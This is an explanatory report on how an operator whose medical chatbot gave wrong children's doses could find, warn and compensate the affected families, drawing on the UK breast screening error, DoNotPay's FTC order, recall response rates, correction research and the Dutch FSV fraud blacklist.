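Several people could have corrected the definition before the letters went out. In March 2017, a screening unit noticed that the software considered only the year of birth, and the supplier confirmed that the programme had set it up that way. In early 2018, researchers running a related trial told the agency that their algorithm matched the programme's design, and one of the agency's own quality-assurance leads gave similar advice. The Review found that the agency didn't fully consider what either had said. The pharmacy should therefore show its draft rule to the people who built the chatbot and to a pharmacist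 who had no part in finding the fault.

There is a case for what the officials did. Hunt chose the highest estimate so that no woman would be left out, and the Review thought he was right to make the announcement given the advice he had. In a survey for the Review, the most common reaction to the letter was relief or reassurance (25%), while 10% of women were angry and 10% were worried. But only 2,496 women answered, about 2% of those invited, and they may not be typical. An extra screening also has risks, since it can find cancers that would never have caused trouble. There is little evidence that it helps women over 70.

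The survey also suggests that an operator would learn little by waiting for complaints. About 14% of respondents had realised before the publicity that they hadn't received an invitation. Only a quarter of those raised it with anyone, or 86 women, 3% of all respondents.

Screening units heard the news on the same day as the public and then waited, sometimes two weeks or more, for the names of women in their area. Worried callers overwhelmed the units' staff, and the national helpline sometimes gave wrong advice. The pharmacy should brief its phone staff before it sends the first message.

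### What the notice has to say

A useful notice states what the chatbot told the parent, what was wrong with it and what to do now. For the child who weighs 14 kg, it might read:

> On 14 March our chatbot told you to give 10 ml of Drug A twice a day. That is too much for your child. Do not give more than 7 ml at a time. Do not stop the medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. Please call us today on the number printed on your medicine label.

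The notice should also list the symptoms that need urgent care and explain how the pharmacy knew whom to contact. If the pharmacy isn't sure that the dose was wrong, it should say so and ask the parent to check the strength on the bottle.

The same text could reveal a family's private information on the lock screen of a shared tablet. Anyone who glances at the inbox can learn the diagnosis from a subject line such as "Your child's epilepsy medicine". If a phone number now belongs to a stranger, sending the full notice there would itself be a personal data breach.

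The pharmacy could use a neutral subject line, such as "Safety message from your pharmacy", and show the details only after the parent signs in. Some parents will ignore such a vague message, so for the most dangerous doses the pharmacy should phone, ask for the account holder, and mention the medicine only after confirming who has answered. Staff shouldn't leave the details on voicemail.

Fraudsters can copy a notice as soon as news of the fault gets out, especially if the pharmacy is offering refunds. A genuine notice should therefore contain no link and ask for no password or card number. Parents can open the app themselves or call a number they already have. The pharmacy can also publish the wording of the notice on its website so that parents can compare the two.

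### DoNotPay's email to past subscribers

Anthropic announced its 2025 faults publicly, but DoNotPay, which sold an AI legal service, had to write to its customers individually. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether its "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The final order, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025).

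The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave DoNotPay 180 days to email every subscriber from the years it covered whose address the company had, and 30 days to email anyone it identified later. After a year, the company had to report under penalty of perjury how many customers it had identified. An operator could adopt this reporting requirement even without a regulator, because it discourages a company from stopping after a few emails.

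The order required only a list of subscribers, not a record of what the service had written for each of them, and the email was similarly general. It said that the FTC considered some of the advertising false and that the company had agreed to change it. It did not suggest that customers have a lawyer check the documents they had already used. The FTC's complaint lists divorce settlements and restraining orders among the service's advertised features, and a mistake in one of those could matter for years. Someone who subscribed in January 2021 might have waited until July 2025 for the email.

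In the FTC's defence, its case was about advertising, and the agency hadn't identified particular faulty documents. A more specific warning would have required someone to review the documents first. But a sentence advising customers to have important documents checked would have been easy to add.

The required subject line was "DoNotPay Settlement of FTC False Advertising Case", and the email began by telling recipients that they had been customers. That is harmless for most people, but someone who had secretly used the service to prepare a restraining order against a partner would have had good reason to fear that subject line appearing in a shared inbox.

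### How many people would act

The FTC's refunds give a rough idea of how many people respond when an organisation has a list of them. In 2024 the agency used companies' customer lists to send payments in 26 cases. According to its annual report on refunds, 59% of the eligible people had cashed their payments by the end of the year, and the average was 81% in the 17 cases where the agency had completed a first round of payments. When the agency has no reliable list, it has to advertise and ask people to apply, and between 5% and 50% of those eligible usually do.

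Product recalls show a similar gap. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the correction rate for recalled products already in consumers' hands at about 6%. Car makers can write to registered owners, and US road safety officials estimated in 2015 that about three quarters of recalled vehicles got repaired.

| Method | Rate borrowed from | Parents who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the 760 on the list | FTC payments so far, 59% | 448 |
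| Messages to the 760 on the list | Car recalls, 75% | 570 |
| Messages to the 760 on the list | FTC cases with a completed first round, 81% | 616 |
| Public appeal to all 800 | Consumer product recalls, 6% | 48 |
| Public appeal to all 800 | FTC claims processes, 5% to 50% | 40 to 400 |

These comparisons are loose, because cashing a cheque takes less effort than driving a car to a garage, and a parent has more reason to act on a warning about a child's medicine than to do either. The cases with lists also differed in other ways from those without, so the list may not account for the whole gap. The size of the payment does not fully explain the differences in how many people cashed it either. About 44% of Pyrex buyers cashed payments of about $9, compared with 89% of Opendoor customers, whose payments averaged about $1,130. But 89% of CafePress customers also cashed their payments, which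 were only about $18 each.

Repeated attempts help reach more people. The FTC checks addresses against postal records before it sends cheques, looks for a newer address when a cheque comes back, and sometimes tries another payment method. When it sent electronic payments to Amazon delivery drivers who had missed earlier payments, it reached another 2,806 people and raised the share paid from 90.3% to 92.3%.

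The pharmacy should add a button for parents to confirm they have read the message, and phone everyone who hasn't pressed it within a day. If 59% responded to the first message, staff would have 312 parents left to call, which would take 52 hours at ten minutes each. This amounts to the FDA's strictest level of recall check, which is practical for a group of only 760 people.

### Whether people believe the correction

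A parent can read the correction and still partly trust the original answer. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, though they did so less if the reports also offered another cause, such as evidence of arson.

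Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of corrections to false information, with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections removed most of the false information's influence, leaving a small correlation of 0.05, where zero would mean no lasting influence. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original error, and less well after a delay or when people had encountered the false claim repeatedly.

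It helps that the correction comes from the pharmacy, which was the source of the error. But it arrives more than a month late, and a parent who has given the wrong dose twice a day for 40 days has repeated it 80 times. The notice should therefore explain the mistake, for example that the chatbot assumed a weaker syrup, so that the parent has something to replace the old answer with. On the phone, staff can ask the parent to read the new dose back. Most of the experiments used invented stories or news items, so a correction about someone's own child could have a smaller or larger effect.

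### The Dutch fraud blacklist

Unlike an operator with no log, the Dutch tax authority had a list of people it might have harmed, but the list was illegal. The list, called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), held signs of possible fraud along with requests for information about people. An investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021) found that staff who added cases in bulk had ticked the "fraud" box by default. They reasoned that about 80% of the returns they examined needed correcting, although an incorrect return isn't necessarily fraudulent. Two departments generally didn't record the results of their investigations in the FSV, so people they had cleared remained under suspicion.

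When staff deleted an entry from the list, the software only hid it, and some entries dated back to 2001. The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million, including €750,000 for incorrect and obsolete data and €250,000 for keeping data far too long, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

The tax authority switched off the FSV on 27 February 2020. On the same day it erased all entries made before 2014, to comply with a seven-year limit it had long ignored. If it had erased the rest too, it would have ended the unlawful storage but lost its best means of telling people they had been on the list. Deleting the older entries may already have removed the explanation some of them wanted.

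The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021) describes how the government tested its notification letter on a panel of citizens, hired extra staff for a dedicated phone line and sent only 2,000 letters at first, so that it could answer questions properly and improve the wording. The government held back letters that might endanger someone or interfere with a criminal investigation. It planned to send the rest by the end of June 2021.

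The letters explained that a second one would follow about the consequences of being on the list. That work ended only in January 2025, almost five years after the switch-off. The results are in the Belastingdienst's *Aanvulling Eindrapport Motie Snels* (2025), the tax authority's final report:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| On the list and within the scope of the review | 305,030 |
| Sent a final letter | 269,944 |
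| Moved, with no known address | 24,787 |
| Died before a final letter | 10,144 |
| Found to have suffered an effect of the listing | 12,847 |
| Sent a letter confirming an effect | 9,258 |
| Paid compensation | 7,340 |

The tax authority concluded that only 4% of the people on the list had suffered an effect because of it. Of those, 28% never received a letter confirming this, mostly because they had died or moved without leaving an address. The tax authority wrote that it had tried several times to find people with no address, using methods that included postcards, phone calls and home visits (Belastingdienst, 2025). Acting sooner would have helped more than any of these methods.

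The delay did improve accuracy, because individual checks later cut the 2023 provisional count of 17,337 affected people by about a quarter. The tax authority could have told everyone sooner that the checks were under way, which was the purpose of its first letter. People who turned out not to be affected also received an apology and were told in Dutch, "We do not see you as a fraudster", which probably mattered more to some of them than money.

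Notices also create work because people can ask to see their data under the GDPR. By 2023, people had made about 15,000 requests to see their FSV data, and the tax authority had answered three quarters of them on time, according to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the Dutch lower house. That is about one request for every 20 people on the list. At the same rate, the pharmacy would receive about 58 requests from the 1,160 people it contacts, and it would normally have a month to answer each one.

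An operator that discovers an unlawful log should immediately stop using it for its original purpose and move a locked copy to a separate team. It should then agree with its regulator how long that team may use the copy to find and inform the people affected. The operator still needs a legal basis for keeping the copy, and its wish to put things right may not be enough.

### Correcting records, paying and deleting

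A wrong dose can remain in someone else's files after the pharmacy warns the parent. If the chatbot can write to the child's medication record or send a summary to a family doctor, the pharmacy should keep a list of those transfers and correct each one. Article 19 of the GDPR may require this for some personal data. For copies the pharmacy can't see, such as a screenshot sent to a grandparent who babysits, it can give the parent a version of the warning to forward that contains no name or diagnosis.

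Small payments should be automatic. The tax authority paid a flat €375, without waiting for a claim if it already had the person's bank account number. The 7,340 payments come to about €2.8 million, less than the authority's fine. A flat sum is quick and spares people from proving a loss, but it gives someone who waited too long for a debt settlement the same amount as someone who barely noticed. The pharmacy could refund every affected parent's fees automatically and handle injuries individually. Accepting the refund shouldn't prevent a parent from claiming more.

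Refund programmes can be cheap to run. In those the FTC closed in 2024, it spent an average of $5.79 per person to return $127.58.

When the work is finished, the pharmacy holds a list of names, medicines and mistakes that is more dangerous than the coded log it came from. It should first delete the records of the 400 unaffected people, once they know their answers were fine. For the others, it may need to keep proof of the notice and the details of any open claim, stored in the claims file, separate from the log. It can keep the totals indefinitely to improve the next search.

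### Rehearsing with a planted fault

The pharmacy can test whether all this works before a child is at risk. It makes up a fictional drug and has 50 staff volunteers ask the chatbot about it through ordinary accounts. A test setting makes the chatbot tell them a dose that is too high, while another 50 volunteers are told the correct dose. An outside auditor keeps the list of who was told which dose and doesn't show it to the people who will run the search.

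The volunteers should ask their questions over about 80 days, so that some entries are nearly due for deletion when the exercise starts. A few of them should close their accounts or change phones in the meantime. The auditor should arrange ten more wrong answers more than 90 days before the search. If the pharmacy finds any of those ten, its deletion has failed.

The clock starts when the auditor reports the fault in the way a parent would, for example with one blurry screenshot. An exercise might produce these results:

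| Measure | How the auditor gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find recipients | From the complaint to the approved list of names | 31 hours |
| Share found | Volunteers with wrong doses who are on the list | 46 of 50 |
| False matches | Volunteers with correct doses who are on the list | 3 of 50 |
| Expired entries found | Wrong answers over 90 days old on the list | 0 of 10 |
| Staff who saw identities | Access records, checked against interviews | 7, against a plan for 3 |
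| Notices confirmed within a day | Volunteers who pressed the button or answered a call | 38 of 46 |

Finding 46 of 50 volunteers is a rate of 92%, but with so few volunteers the true rate could be from about 81% to 98%. The reasons for the four misses are more informative than the rate. If all four people had closed their accounts, the pharmacy is deleting contact details too early, and if their entries lacked the strength of the syrup, it needs to fix the form.

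Seven staff saw names, which is a privacy failure even though the search went well. Access records alone might not have revealed this, because somebody may have exported the list to a spreadsheet and emailed it to colleagues who were helping with the calls, so the auditor should also interview people and search the mail system for a name planted in the list.

The next exercise should use a different kind of fault, such as a missing warning, because staff who have already searched for an excessive dose would know where to look for another. It should also start on a Friday evening, when the trustee's office is closed and the person who approves traces may be travelling.
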